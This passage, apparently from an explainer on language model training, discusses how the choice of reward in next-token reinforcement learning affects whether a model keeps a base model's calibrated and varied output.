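A correct token with a probability of 0.01 earns a reward of 100, which exactly compensates for the model sampling it only once in 100 tries on average.

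The size of the reward affects whether the result still behaves as a base model. Suppose that "is" follows a certain phrase in 60 percent of documents and "was" in 40 percent. The reward above is highest on average when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If every right guess instead earns a fixed reward of 1, a model that samples with those probabilities earns 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 on average, while one that always writes "is" earns 0.6. The fixed reward therefore pushes the model towards a single continuation, and the model loses the calibration and variety of a base model. A reward equal to the logarithm of the probability given to the real token would avoid this.

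With either reward, the model still learns to predict documents rather than to help a user, so it may continue a question with another question. But it writes reasoning first, which most documents don't contain. Dong and colleagues also started from a model that had already been post-trained for reasoning, so the model they produced wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

The models that Wu and colleagues pretrained with altered losses, described earlier, are closer to ordinary base models because they predict each token directly. When the correct token has a probability of 0.5, the standard reward is 2, the version that concentrates probability gives 2.28, and one that spreads it gives 1.63. After 500 billion tokens of pretraining, all versions had similar perplexity, but some had more concentrated distributions than others. Models with nearly the same loss on real text can therefore differ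 in how varied their continuations are.
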